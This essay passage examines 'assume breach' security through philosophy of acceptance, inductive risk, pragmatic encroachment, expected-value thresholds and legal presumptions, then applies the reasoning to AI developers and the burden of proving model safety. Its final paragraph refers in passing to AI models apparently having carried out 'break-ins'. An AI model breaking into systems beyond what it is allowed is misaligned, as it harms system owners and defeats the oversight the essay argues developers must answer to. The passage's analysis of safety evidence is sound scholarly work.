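The company could easily misstate its claim as "either nobody has compromised a sales account, or the loss is at most $200,000". If the chance of a compromise is 0.4%, this statement is at least 99.6% probable even on the undivided network, where a thief could do $5 million of damage. It is probable only because a compromise is unlikely. The company could then support its security claims by pointing to logs that show nothing suspicious, which would put it in much the same position as Clifford's shipowner.

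So the engineers need evidence for the conditional, but not for the claim that someone has compromised the account. The evidence for the conditional is hard to complete, because "at most" covers every route an attacker might find and the engineers can test only the routes they think of. Even if every route they test is closed, an attacker may find another. Anyone judging whether dividing the network was worth the money also has to consider how likely a compromise is.

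Some of what security teams do under this rule requires them to think a breach may actually have happened, not just to consider what would follow if one had. An analyst who searches the logs for an intruder is acting on the chance that there is one. She doesn't have to believe there is, but the search would make no sense if she were certain there wasn't.

### What limits acceptance

Even if acceptance does not have to follow the evidence, a team cannot in practice accept whatever it likes. Soter argues that acceptance takes effort, because people have to keep noticing where the belief they have set aside is guiding them, and stop it. The further a premise is from their evidence, the more of this influence they have to stop. Lennertz gives the extreme case of accepting that gravity does not apply to oneself, which hardly anyone could do for long enough to act on it.

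Soter's account suggests another way to read the NSA's worry that administrators will grow tired of always assuming a breach. Believing something is not tiring, so the fatigue should come from repeatedly acting on something they do not believe. The worry need not mean that the agency wanted administrators to believe there was a breach, as it seemed to. When they are distracted, they are likely to slip back into their actual belief that the network is fine, which is a good reason to build the assumption into the network. If the sales office cannot reach the payroll server, the barrier works even when nobody is thinking about an intruder.

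Lennertz thinks it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside the range of one's own credence. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 10% and 80% should not plan on a 1% chance. If this rule were applied strictly, assuming a breach would be irrational, since a team that puts the chance of an intruder between 0.4% and 3.3% plans as though it were 100%.

Lennertz allows exceptions when the acceptance helps with the task at hand. Suppose you think there is a 1–5% chance that your lost keys are in your office, and your partner refuses to help look for them unless you accept that the chance is 25%. If you need the help, it seems rational to agree. Assuming a breach can be justified in a similar way, because it helps engineers find connections they should cut. This justification doesn't apply to the company's accountant. If the chance of a breach this year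 is one in ten and the loss would be $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000, but an accountant who assumed a breach would enter the whole $200,000.

Bratman also holds that what a person accepts in one context can conflict with what they accept in another, whereas their beliefs should all be consistent. Security teams have to be careful with this freedom. In January the engineers might assume that a thief controls a sales account, and rely on the log server to expose the theft. In March they might assume that an attacker controls the log server, and rely on the sales accounts being safe. Each plan is reasonable, but an attacker who controls both the account and the log server defeats both. The engineers therefore need to consider the two assumptions together at least once.

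### From assumption to belief or accusation

People who act on an assumption for years may come to believe it. Alston, writing about Christians who accept doctrines they do not firmly believe, says that acceptance can turn into belief as a person gets deeper into the religion. Soter suggests this might happen because people who accept something for a long time look for different evidence and pay attention to different things, so they end up with different evidence from everyone else.

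Some of this is just learning. A team that assumes a breach keeps better logs, and if those logs show an intruder, the team should believe there is one. It would be more worrying if a team that had planned around an intruder for a year began to treat every mistyped password as evidence of one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people come to believe what they have to argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions. The organizers randomly assign each speaker a side, so a difference between the two sides is unlikely to come from what the speakers already thought. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that side. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when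 the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. An earlier version of the paper (2019) reports that debaters also became more willing to donate money in line with their assigned side.

These debaters were trying to persuade other people, which the builder doesn't have to do. The result probably applies best to a head of security who has to ask the board for money every year. If she keeps arguing that attackers are effectively inside, she may partly convince herself. An engineer who divides a network without having to argue for it has less reason to do so. We can only guess how much either person's beliefs would change, since planning around a premise differs from debating it.

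A team could easily check itself with a bet like the builder's. Every few months, its members could write down the odds at which they would bet that investigators would find an intruder. If they become more willing to bet on an intruder without new evidence, they are starting to believe the assumption.

A team can also start to treat an assumption as grounds for an accusation, even if nobody's beliefs change. Paglieri describes walking through part of a big city where it is prudent to act as if any passer-by might snatch your bag. You hold on to the bag, but you would not report any of them to the police without further evidence.

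Refusing an employee's request because it comes from an unfamiliar laptop is like keeping a hand on your bag. The company needs no evidence against her to do it, and if it runs the same check on everyone, it singles nobody out. But if the company tells her manager that she may be a thief, he will reasonably infer that it has evidence about her in particular. The engineers' assumption isn't such evidence, because they assumed the same about every account, including the manager's. What the company should presume about her in public, until someone produces evidence, is a separate question from how it should design its network.

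## How the cost of error changes the evidence required

Claim (c), that nobody should believe a claim without sufficient evidence, leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Perhaps that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If so, a company that a breach could ruin might need less evidence than other companies to conclude that it has been breached, and claim (c) would no longer count against assuming a breach. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how the harm a mistake would do affects the evidence people need. Their arguments give good reason to think that high stakes make it harder to conclude that a network is safe, but very little reason to think that they make it easier to conclude that someone has broken in.

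### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

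Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their work, and not only when they choose a topic or apply a result. He compared two factory tests. People should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

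Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, shows that it can arise long before anyone draws a conclusion. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth group as a control, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer and may weaken the rules on it, while calling it cancerous may cause needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

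A security analyst makes similar judgments all day. A login from Lisbon at 3 a.m. could be an employee on vacation or someone who stole her password. The number of incidents in the annual report depends on how the analyst classifies hundreds of doubtful cases like this.

Another of Douglas's examples seems to support the company that wants to assume a breach on little evidence. Emergency rooms act on weak evidence of a heart attack, and accept a very high rate of false alarms, because missing a real one would be so bad. Courts do the opposite, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

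But it is only enough for treating the patient as if she were having a heart attack. The doctor who keeps her overnight may think there is a one-in-twenty chance of one, and the fact that she might die is no reason to raise that estimate. Rudner's argument is about accepting hypotheses, which people can do without believing them, whereas claim (c) is about belief. The serious consequences of an error can therefore lower the amount of evidence a security team needs before acting on the possibility of an intruder, without changing what its members should believe.

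### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

His main example was a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99% probable that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor wants to use it on a child, and a vet wants to use it on a pet monkey. The same 99% might be enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist announces that she accepts the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus, she may mislead the doctor. If she applies the stricter standard to everyone and rejects it, she may deprive the monkey of the vaccine. She does better to give both the doctor and the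 vet the 99% figure.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Douglas thinks that Jeffrey's approach only moves the value judgment to an earlier step, where it is harder to see.

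Jeffrey seems right about the scientist's state of mind, since someone can be 99% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her confidence. Publishing a number is different, because other people will rely on it and somebody has to decide that it is good enough to print. The number may also depend on earlier judgments, such as which rats had tumors, and scientists can't always correct for errors in those judgments. Douglas mentions studies that take causes of death from death certificates, which are especially unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, though nobody knows quite how unreliable.

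Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report results. For example, an adviser who must rate a risk "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide which word describes a 3% risk, and will probably consider how the government might respond to each.

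Dividing the work as Jeffrey suggests is still worthwhile where people can manage it. A company board told only that "the network is safe" cannot tell whether the security team applied the standard for the child or the one for the monkey. If the board is instead told that the chance of a serious loss this year is about 2%, and that the analysts counted doubtful logins as attacks, it can weigh the costs itself.

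### Hannah's paycheck

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and argue that the cost of error affects what people *know*. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, and its best-known examples come from Jason Stanley's 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. Schroeder (2008) quotes them in full in *Stakes, Withholding, and the Subject-Sensitivity of 'Knows'*. In one, Hannah and her wife Sarah drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their paychecks and find long lines. Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. They have no bills due, so she says they can come back tomorrow because she knows the bank will be open.

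In the other version, a bill is coming due and their account is nearly empty, so they must deposit the money by Saturday. Sarah points out that banks do change their hours. Hannah now says she doesn't know the bank will be open. She has the same evidence as before, her visit two weeks ago. If she is right both times, whether she knows depends partly on the bill.

In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath argue from what a person in Hannah's position should do, rather than from how she talks. If she knows, when little is at stake, that the bank will be open on Saturday, and raising the stakes can't take this knowledge away, then she still knows it when the bill is due. She also knows that if the bank will be open, waiting until Saturday is her best option, because it saves her standing in line. So she knows that waiting is best, and she should wait. But with the bill due, she clearly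 should not wait. At least one of these claims must be false, and Fantl and McGrath reject the assumption that stakes can't affect knowledge.

Evidentialists can instead deny that knowing something always entitles a person to act on it. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, reports the example of a surgeon who knows from the chart that the left kidney is the one to remove, but reasonably checks again just before operating. Hannah might likewise know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to go in and ask. Timothy Williamson suggests that she may know it without knowing that she knows it, a shortcoming that people judge more harshly when the stakes are high.

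Another reply is that stakes can affect belief but not evidence. According to *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, a person believes something outright only if her degree of belief is high enough for her to be willing to act on it. In both versions, Hannah might have a credence of 0.95 that the bank will be open. That is enough for her to drive home when nothing is due, but not when she could miss a bill payment. Her evidence justifies 0.95 in both cases, and the bill affects only whether 0.95 is enough to count as outright belief.

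This reply seems the most convincing, since it explains why Hannah hesitates without making her evidence depend on her bank balance. The dispute isn't settled, though. Kim finds the experiments on how ordinary people use "know" inconclusive. In *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, Anderson and Hawthorne (2019) argue that the slogan "the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know" fits badly with another idea common among defenders of pragmatic encroachment, that falling short of certainty can affect what a person is justified in doing. A security team can act without settling the dispute, because on any of these views Hannah should go into the bank, and a team with a lot to lose should check its network even if last month's logs showed nothing unusual.

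### High stakes are not evidence of an intruder

The bill gives Hannah no reason to think the bank will be closed. Fantl and McGrath give the example of a die. If someone offers you a large bet that it will land on six, the offer does not make a six less probable.

Stanley's own theory is a partial exception. He identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so when the bill means that Hannah no longer knows the bank will be open, the probability that it will be closed rises from zero. Fantl and McGrath find this implausible, and the change would make no difference to a team that already thinks there is some chance of an intruder.

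Suppose a security team is 97% confident that its network is clean. If the network holds only the lunch menu, the team might fairly say that it knows the network is clean. If the network holds the payroll, the team probably should not say that. It cannot claim in either case that there is an intruder, because the chance of one is still only 3%. Likewise, the more damage a misaligned AI model could do, the more evidence its developer needs before claiming to know that the model is safe, but the size of the possible damage is not evidence that the model is misaligned.

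Between believing that the network is clean and believing that it isn't, the team can withhold judgment. Schroeder offers a simple model of when this is rational. Let E be the strength of the evidence for a claim, M the cost of failing to believe it if it is true, and W the cost of believing it if it is false. Believing the claim is at least as reasonable as withholding judgment only if

E + M ≥ W.

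In one of Schroeder's examples, Hannah and Sarah are engineers choosing between two alloys for a space shuttle. Early research favors the first alloy, but a mistake could kill astronauts, so W is very high. They can wait for more research, so M is low. They should withhold judgment, without concluding that the first alloy will fail.

There is little evidence for the claim that an intruder is inside the company's network, so E is low. M is low too, because the company can divide its network and watch its logs without deciding whether the claim is true. W is not trivial, given what investigators and lawyers cost. So under the model, the team should withhold judgment here as well.

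Schroeder also describes a case where high stakes might favor believing in the worse possibility. On a game show, Hannah has to say whether the bank will be open tomorrow. A correct answer doubles her money, a wrong "yes" loses all of it, and a wrong "no" lets her keep what she has. She also loses everything if she doesn't answer in time. Schroeder thinks it may be more rational for her to believe that the bank will be closed than that it will be open, even though her evidence suggests it will be open. He admits that the case is controversial.

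But the rules of the show only force Hannah to give an answer. She can say "no" on air and still think that the bank will probably be open. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, makes a similar point about an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Gordon works for the CIA and is suspected of being a double agent. His colleagues would run serious risks if they wrongly took him to be innocent, and Mele thinks this biases them towards believing that he is guilty. Lynch replies that they might believe he is probably innocent and still treat him as guilty as a precaution, which would be acceptance without belief.

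So claim (c) survives. The cost of error can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, but it can't stand in for evidence.

### When a precaution is worth its price

The cost of error matters most in deciding what to do. Jeffrey used a standard rule for such choices, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The rule gives a simple test of whether to buy a precaution.

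Suppose a company faces a possible loss L, with probability p. It can pay c for a precaution that would prevent a fraction e of the loss. Without the precaution, its expected loss is pL. With it, the company pays c for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth buying when

c + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to c < peL, or

p > c/(eL).

If the precaution costs $100,000 and would prevent half of a $20 million loss, the threshold is 100,000/(0.5 × 20,000,000), or 1%. The company should buy the precaution if it thinks the chance of the loss is more than 1%, even if it thinks the loss is unlikely.

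| | c | e | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100,000 | 0.5 | $20 million | 1% |
| The precaution costs twice as much | $200,000 | 0.5 | $20 million | 2% |
| It prevents half as much | $100,000 | 0.25 | $20 million | 2% |
| The loss is ten times larger | $100,000 | 0.5 | $200 million | 0.1% |
| The loss is ten times smaller | $100,000 | 0.5 | $2 million | 10% |

If the loss is only $200,000, the threshold reaches 100%. If the loss is smaller, the company should save its money even when the loss is certain. As the loss grows, the threshold approaches zero, so a large enough imaginary disaster could seem to justify almost any expense, which is a serious problem for the rule.

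The probability has to cover the same period as the cost. In the earlier example, the company had a one-in-ten chance of a break-in each year and about a 0.4% chance that someone was inside on a given day. Suppose one in five break-ins leads to the $20 million loss. If the $100,000 pays for a year of protection, the relevant probability is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, which is above the threshold. A team that mistakenly used the 0.4% would reject the precaution. The case for buying the protection therefore depends on the forecast that someone may get in this year.

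The company can also use the rule to decide when to stop adding precautions. After the first precaution, a successful attack would cost $10 million. A second precaution at the same price that halved the remaining loss would have a threshold of 2%, so at a 2% chance the company would break even on it. A third that halved the loss again would have a threshold of 4%, so the company should not buy it.

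Dollars are only a rough measure of harm. Jeffrey points out that someone of moderate means might sensibly accept a favorable bet for $1 and refuse the same bet for $1,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $20 million should count the loss as worse than $20 million, which lowers the threshold. A precaution can also harm people as well as cost money. Pinto (2002), in *Reasons*, gives the example of hearing from friends that a man called Smith is a scoundrel. That might be enough reason to leave Smith off a fishing trip, but not to fire him. Each response has its own threshold, so there is no single probability at which people should start treating Smith as a scoundrel, or a network as breached.

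### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US officials were worried about a report that al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist at a campfire in Kandahar. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* recounts what followed, drawing on a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. Vice President Dick Cheney called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The magazine Commonweal quotes a longer version, in which he added that this was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence". Suskind called the principle the one percent doctrine and gave his book the same name.

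Separating analysis from action is the sound part of the doctrine, though Suskind objects to it. Emergency room doctors also act on possibilities they think unlikely. In an interview with Democracy Now! about *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said that the doctrine let the United States operate in an "evidence-free realm". But as he quotes Cheney, Cheney did not ask analysts to believe that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, and they could continue to put the chance at 1%. The government would still need evidence for that estimate, which is itself a claim about the world.

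The doctrine's mistake is to ignore that 1% when choosing a response. If the company has a 1% chance of losing $20 million, a precaution that would halve the loss is worth $100,000. If it treats the loss as certain, it will pay up to $10 million, a hundred times too much. Treating a larger loss as certain is the same mistake. Even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies an enormous effort to prevent it, but a certain attack would justify a hundred times more.

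The doctrine also gives no way to choose between dangers, since it treats a 1% chance and a 50% chance alike. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* criticizes this kind of thinking for using time and money that could go into estimating how probable various threats are. A drastic response may itself have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Anyone applying the doctrine consistently would have to treat that disaster as certain too, and so would have equally good reason to act and not to act. This matters most when the response could kill people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind describes Cheney applying the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein's possible weapons.

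A defender of the doctrine might say that nobody knew whether the chance was 1%, so there was no number to use. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The company's worst outcome is a loss of L without the precaution and c + (1 − e)L with it. Minimax therefore recommends the precaution whenever c is less than eL, just as if the loss were certain.

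Jeffrey describes minimax as treating the world as a game against an intelligent and malevolent Nature, and objects that people's fears have no effect on what Nature does. He allows that extreme caution may sometimes be right, but says we lack an account of when. Computer security supplies part of that account, because attackers are intelligent and malevolent. An intruder who has taken over a sales account will look for the most damaging route from there, so engineers have good reason to plan for it. But this doesn't justify assuming that every network has an intruder, because whether one gets into a particular network remains a matter of probability.

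A company does not need to know the exact probability of a breach to decide on a precaution. If its experts' estimates range from 2% to 10% a year, all of them justify a precaution that is worth taking at 1% or more, and none justifies one that is worth taking only at 15% or more.

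## Presumptions and the burden of proof

When the experts' estimates of a risk fall on both sides of the threshold for a precaution, or nobody will give a number, the company still has to decide whether the sales office keeps its connection to the payroll server. The decision may then depend on who has the burden of proof. On the same evidence, the connection would stay if the security team had to show that an attack is likely, but be removed if the sales office had to show that one is unlikely.

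"Assume breach" can roughly be understood as a decision to put the burden of proof on whoever says the network is clean. A burden of proof only determines which side loses if the argument ends in doubt, so assigning it is not evidence that an intruder exists.

### The burdens in a murder trial

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof, which is how strong the case has to be.

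Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, use the example of a murder trial. The prosecution must prove that the defendant killed someone and meant to. If the defendant pleads self-defense, he has to produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim draw a knife, but he doesn't have to convince the jury. Once he has done so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defense, and if it can't, he goes free. On this issue the defendant carries the burden of production and the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion.

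Legal theorists also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would probably lose if the trial stopped now. After the witness testifies, the prosecution bears it. If the prosecution then plays a video in which the other man is unarmed, the burden shifts to the defendant. Prakken and Sartor, in *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, point out that the law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, whereas each side judges the tactical burden for itself by estimating its risk of losing, and this burden can shift any number of times.

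Macagno and Walton also describe Carneades, a computer model of argument that defines standards of proof by comparing the weights of arguments. Let P be the weight of the strongest argument for a claim and C the weight of the strongest argument against it.

- On a preponderance of the evidence, P must be greater than C.
- For clear and convincing evidence, P must also exceed a threshold α, and P − C must exceed a threshold β.
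- For proof beyond reasonable doubt, C must also be below a threshold γ.

The model doesn't fix values for the thresholds α, β and γ. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the prosecution has an argument of weight 0.8 against a defense argument of weight 0.3. The prosecution meets the first two standards but not the third. Even if it raised the weight of its own argument to 0.95, it would still fail the third, because the defense argument would still have a weight of 0.3, which is enough for reasonable doubt. A board that tells its security team to "prove" that an attack is likely has assigned a burden of proof but hasn't said which of these standards the team has to meet.

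### Proceeding until there is reason to stop

Under a common legal rule, if nobody has heard from a missing man for seven years, a court presumes that he is dead so that his heirs can inherit. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used legal rules like this as her model in her 1983 essay "On Presumption". She describes a presumption as a rule that people who have established one fact should proceed as if another were true, unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that it isn't. Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, quotes her remark that such rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them".

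The judge doesn't have to believe that the man is dead. Mendonca argues in *Presunciones* that legal presumptions are best understood as acceptance in Cohen's sense. The builder who budgeted for the highest bill chose his own premise, whereas a legal presumption obliges the judge to accept the man's death once someone has proved the seven years of silence.

The need for a decision doesn't show which way to decide, and a court could just as easily presume that the missing man is alive. Ullmann-Margalit therefore requires a separate justification for the choice, which can be epistemic, moral or procedural, according to Godden and Walton's *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (2007). The presumption of death has an epistemic justification, because most people who have been missing for seven years are probably dead, and a procedural one, because it allows the estate to be settled.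 The presumption of innocence has a moral justification, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. That justification holds even if most defendants are guilty, as Prakken and Sartor think they are.

Assuming a breach is more like presuming a defendant innocent than presuming a missing person dead. A company with clean logs probably has no intruder today, so the justification has to come from the harm that missing one would do.

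Ullmann-Margalit thought that probability was neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Engel objects that this separates presumptions too much from evidence. People can suppose anything, even that the moon is made of green cheese, but they can't presume just anything. Engel's objection seems right for security. Companies have discovered intruders after months in which their logs showed nothing unusual. These cases give the presumption of a breach some basis in evidence, though they fall well short of showing that a particular company has an intruder.

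Another difficulty is who can set the rule. Alfred Sidgwick, writing in 1884, accepted that courts can assign burdens of proof but doubted that anyone can do so in ordinary argument. There, he wrote, laying the burden on someone is not demanding proof but only asking for it, or "to request it as a favour" (quoted in Godden and Walton). A company's board can impose a presumption on its own sales office, but a critic of the company would need a legislature or a court to impose one on the board.

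### A presumption is not a piece of evidence

In an example from Prakken and Sartor, Italian tax law presumes that a sale of real estate between spouses is really a gift, which carries a higher tax. Suppose John sells his house to his wife Mary, the tax office demands the higher amount, and John produces her check for the full price. The presumption then no longer applies, and the office can't weigh it against the check, because it was a rule only for cases without such evidence. The office can still make the factual claim that married couples usually give each other things rather than sell them, or show that John handed the money back.

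The same distinction helps an analyst investigating a 3 a.m. login from Lisbon. She can take into account how often thieves steal passwords at companies like hers, but the company's policy of assuming a breach gives her no further reason to suspect the login, or to doubt a hotel bill from Lisbon if the employee produces one.

A company can presume that an employee is honest until someone produces evidence against her, and still build its network as if a thief had her password. The first presumption guards against falsely accusing her, while the second protects the payroll. They would conflict only if the company treated either as a finding about what she had done.

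### Anne's umbrella

*On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions* (Bodlović, 2021) gives an example of a presumption outside the law. Anne and Jim are about to leave home on a cloudy winter day to meet a friend, and a weather website gives a 50% chance of rain. If they don't decide at once whether to take an umbrella, they risk being late.

Anne could take an umbrella and not need it, or leave it, get soaked and perhaps fall ill. The second mistake would be worse because she cares more about her health than about convenience, so she presumes that it will rain and takes the umbrella. Bodlović calls this a practical presumption. It requires that the decision can't wait, that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, and that one mistake would be worse than the other.

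In his contrasting example, Andy looks out of the window, sees what looks like his cat in a tree, and concludes that his cat is in the tree. His wife Jane, a radical skeptic, points out that his senses might be deceiving him. Andy still relies on a cognitive presumption, which people adopt because it is the most plausible answer available. He could avoid every error of perception by never trusting his eyes, but then he would learn almost nothing.

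Practical and cognitive presumptions differ in what happens when an argument ends in a tie. *Presumptions in argumentation* (Bodlović, 2022) illustrates the practical kind with Jim, who tries to talk Anne out of taking an umbrella and has to show that the chance of rain is below 40%. He can meet the burden of production at first with weak evidence, such as a forecast of 45%. But if the best he can establish by the time they leave is 41%, they take the umbrella, because any remaining doubt counts in Anne's favor. If the arguments for and against a cognitive presumption are equally strong, both sides should suspend judgment.

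Bodlović considers the objection that Anne doesn't need a presumption, because she could compare the chance of rain with how much she minds getting wet. He replies that "presumably, it will rain" describes her tentative commitment to act on a claim she lacks sufficient evidence for, and adds no new fact to her reasoning. This is a fairly modest defense. When Anne and Jim agree on the probabilities and how bad each outcome would be, the presumption adds little to the comparison. It is more useful when they disagree or have no numbers, because it settles what they should do if they are still arguing when it is time to go.

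### Two presumptions about one network

The company with clean logs should hold the cognitive presumption that nobody is inside its network today, since that is by far the most plausible answer if the chance of an intruder is between 0.4% and 3.3%. It can still hold the practical presumption that somebody is. It can therefore truthfully tell a customer that it thinks its network is clean while it continues to separate the payroll server from the sales office.

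But Anne's chance of rain was 50%, and the company's chance of an intruder is about 3%. Bodlović's policy is to guard against the greater harm unless someone proves it unlikely, but he gives no formula for how unlikely it has to be. If the 40% that Jim had to get below were the general standard, a sales manager could defeat "assume breach" just by citing the 3%.

The rule for buying precautions can supply the missing standard. A 40% threshold makes sense for a couple who mind carrying an umbrella 40% as much as getting soaked. The threshold for the company's $100,000 precaution was 1% a year, so the sales manager has to show that the annual chance of the loss is below 1%. If the best evidence indicates a 2% chance, he has failed to do so, even though he is right that the loss probably won't happen.

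A manager who objects to moving the whole company to new offices that have no internet connection should find it much easier to make the case, because the move costs much more.

### What defeats a presumption

Suppose Jim discovers that it is April 1st and that the website is forecasting a 50% chance of rain everywhere in the world as a joke. Philosophers call this discovery an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason to trust the forecast without showing that the forecast is wrong. Anne has lost her only source, so it might seem that she should leave the umbrella at home.

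Bodlović argues that it depends on how likely rain was before anyone looked at the website. If rain falls on about half the days at that time of year, Anne should still take the umbrella, because she presumed rain out of uncertainty and is still as uncertain as before. Jim's joke would have a different effect if rain were rare or common in that season. The effect would also be different if Jane told Andy that the neighbor has a cat exactly like his.

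| Likelihood before the discredited evidence | Practical presumption: "It will rain" | Cognitive presumption: "Andy's cat is in the tree" |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | Stands; Anne takes the umbrella | Falls; Andy suspends judgment |
| Clearly likely | Lapses, because Anne now expects rain; she still takes the umbrella | Stands |
| Clearly unlikely | Falls; Anne leaves the umbrella | Falls |

Suppose a company based its 2% estimate on a security vendor's report, and a journalist finds that the vendor made up the figures. If the company's insurer also puts the chance at about 2%, the precaution is still worth buying. If all the other evidence suggests 0.1%, it isn't. If the likelihood is unknown, Bodlović's account implies that the presumption stands, since he treats unknown likelihoods like equal ones.

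This last result is hard to accept without some limit. A vendor could invent a threat, get caught, and still make the sale because exposing the lie left everyone uncertain. Bodlović's account explains why discrediting a source isn't enough to defeat a practical presumption, but it needs a separate test for which threats deserve one.

He borrows the philosopher David Godden's list of four ways to defeat a presumption. An opponent can attack a premise, for instance by showing that the decision can wait a month while investigators search the network. She can show that the rule doesn't apply, for instance because the server holds no sensitive data. She can appeal to a more important concern, as a hospital's doctors might if dividing the network would keep them from patients' records in an emergency. Or she can show directly that the presumed fact is false or sufficiently unlikely.

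This last method is the hardest for assume breach. Clean logs are weak evidence that nobody is inside, and even a thorough search that finds nobody today gives little assurance about next month. Bodlović notes that a presumption is stronger when the opponent has less time or poorer access to evidence. A sales manager with one afternoon and no permission to read the logs therefore faces a much stronger presumption than one with six months and an outside investigator.

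A security team could exploit the burden of proof by demanding evidence that it knows nobody can supply. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that a presumption nobody can defeat is a presumption in name only. A team that calls its assumption a presumption should therefore be able to say what would change its mind. For example, it might agree to remove a barrier if a year of testing showed that, without the barrier, no sales account could reach anything valuable, or if the barrier cost more than the loss it was likely to prevent.

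### When nobody has shown that a system is safe

Logicians traditionally classed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Someone who argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't has given no reason to believe in ghosts. Yet practical presumptions rely on something similar. In Bodlović's reconstruction, Anne takes an umbrella because nobody has proved that it won't rain. A court likewise acquits a defendant when the prosecution has failed to prove guilt.

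These arguments work because they end in an action. If nobody has shown that a bridge is safe, that can be a good reason to close it, but not to announce that engineers have found it unsafe. People easily make this mistake, as some officials did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they took the country's failure to account for weapons to mean that it still had them.

In work published from 2004 onwards, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn gave a Bayesian account of when a lack of evidence supports a belief. They argue that this depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if there was any, and on how probable the claim was beforehand. For example, "nobody has found side effects" is a much stronger argument that a drug is safe if fifty good trials have looked for them than if nobody has looked.

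Suppose a developer thinks a new AI model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. There is a test that 90% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones pass. If nobody has run the test, nobody has shown the model to be safe, but that would be equally true whether the model was sound or flawed, so the chance of a flaw stays at 10%.

If the developer runs the test and the model fails, the chance of a flaw becomes

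(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 44%.

If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 3.6%. So a failed attempt to show safety can be evidence of danger, while the absence of any attempt is not. Even after the failed test, the model is more likely to be sound than flawed. The developer has a strong reason to delay the release and investigate further, but would be wrong to report that the test had shown the model to be unsafe.

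The argument also fails when it is used to show that a model is safe. If nobody has tested the model, the fact that nobody has shown it to be unsafe is very little evidence of safety. A developer who presents that fact as a finding of safety is making the same mistake as the believer in ghosts.

### Who should carry the burden for advanced AI

In *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, Bodlović (2020) collects the principles people use to decide who has to prove what. One is to give the burden to whoever has better access to the evidence. If David says it's Luke's turn to buy the drinks, and Luke has the receipt for the last round in his pocket, Luke should take it out, even though David started the argument. Another is to give the burden to whoever is less biased. If David is thinking of buying Luke's car, he shouldn't leave it to Luke to prove that it runs well. Luke knows the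 car best, but he wants to sell it.

An AI developer is in Luke's position in both cases. It has the training records, the internal tests and the logs. Anthropic, for example, could search its own records for further break-ins by its models, which a critic could only have asked it to do. But the developer also wants to sell the model, so its word alone should not settle the matter.

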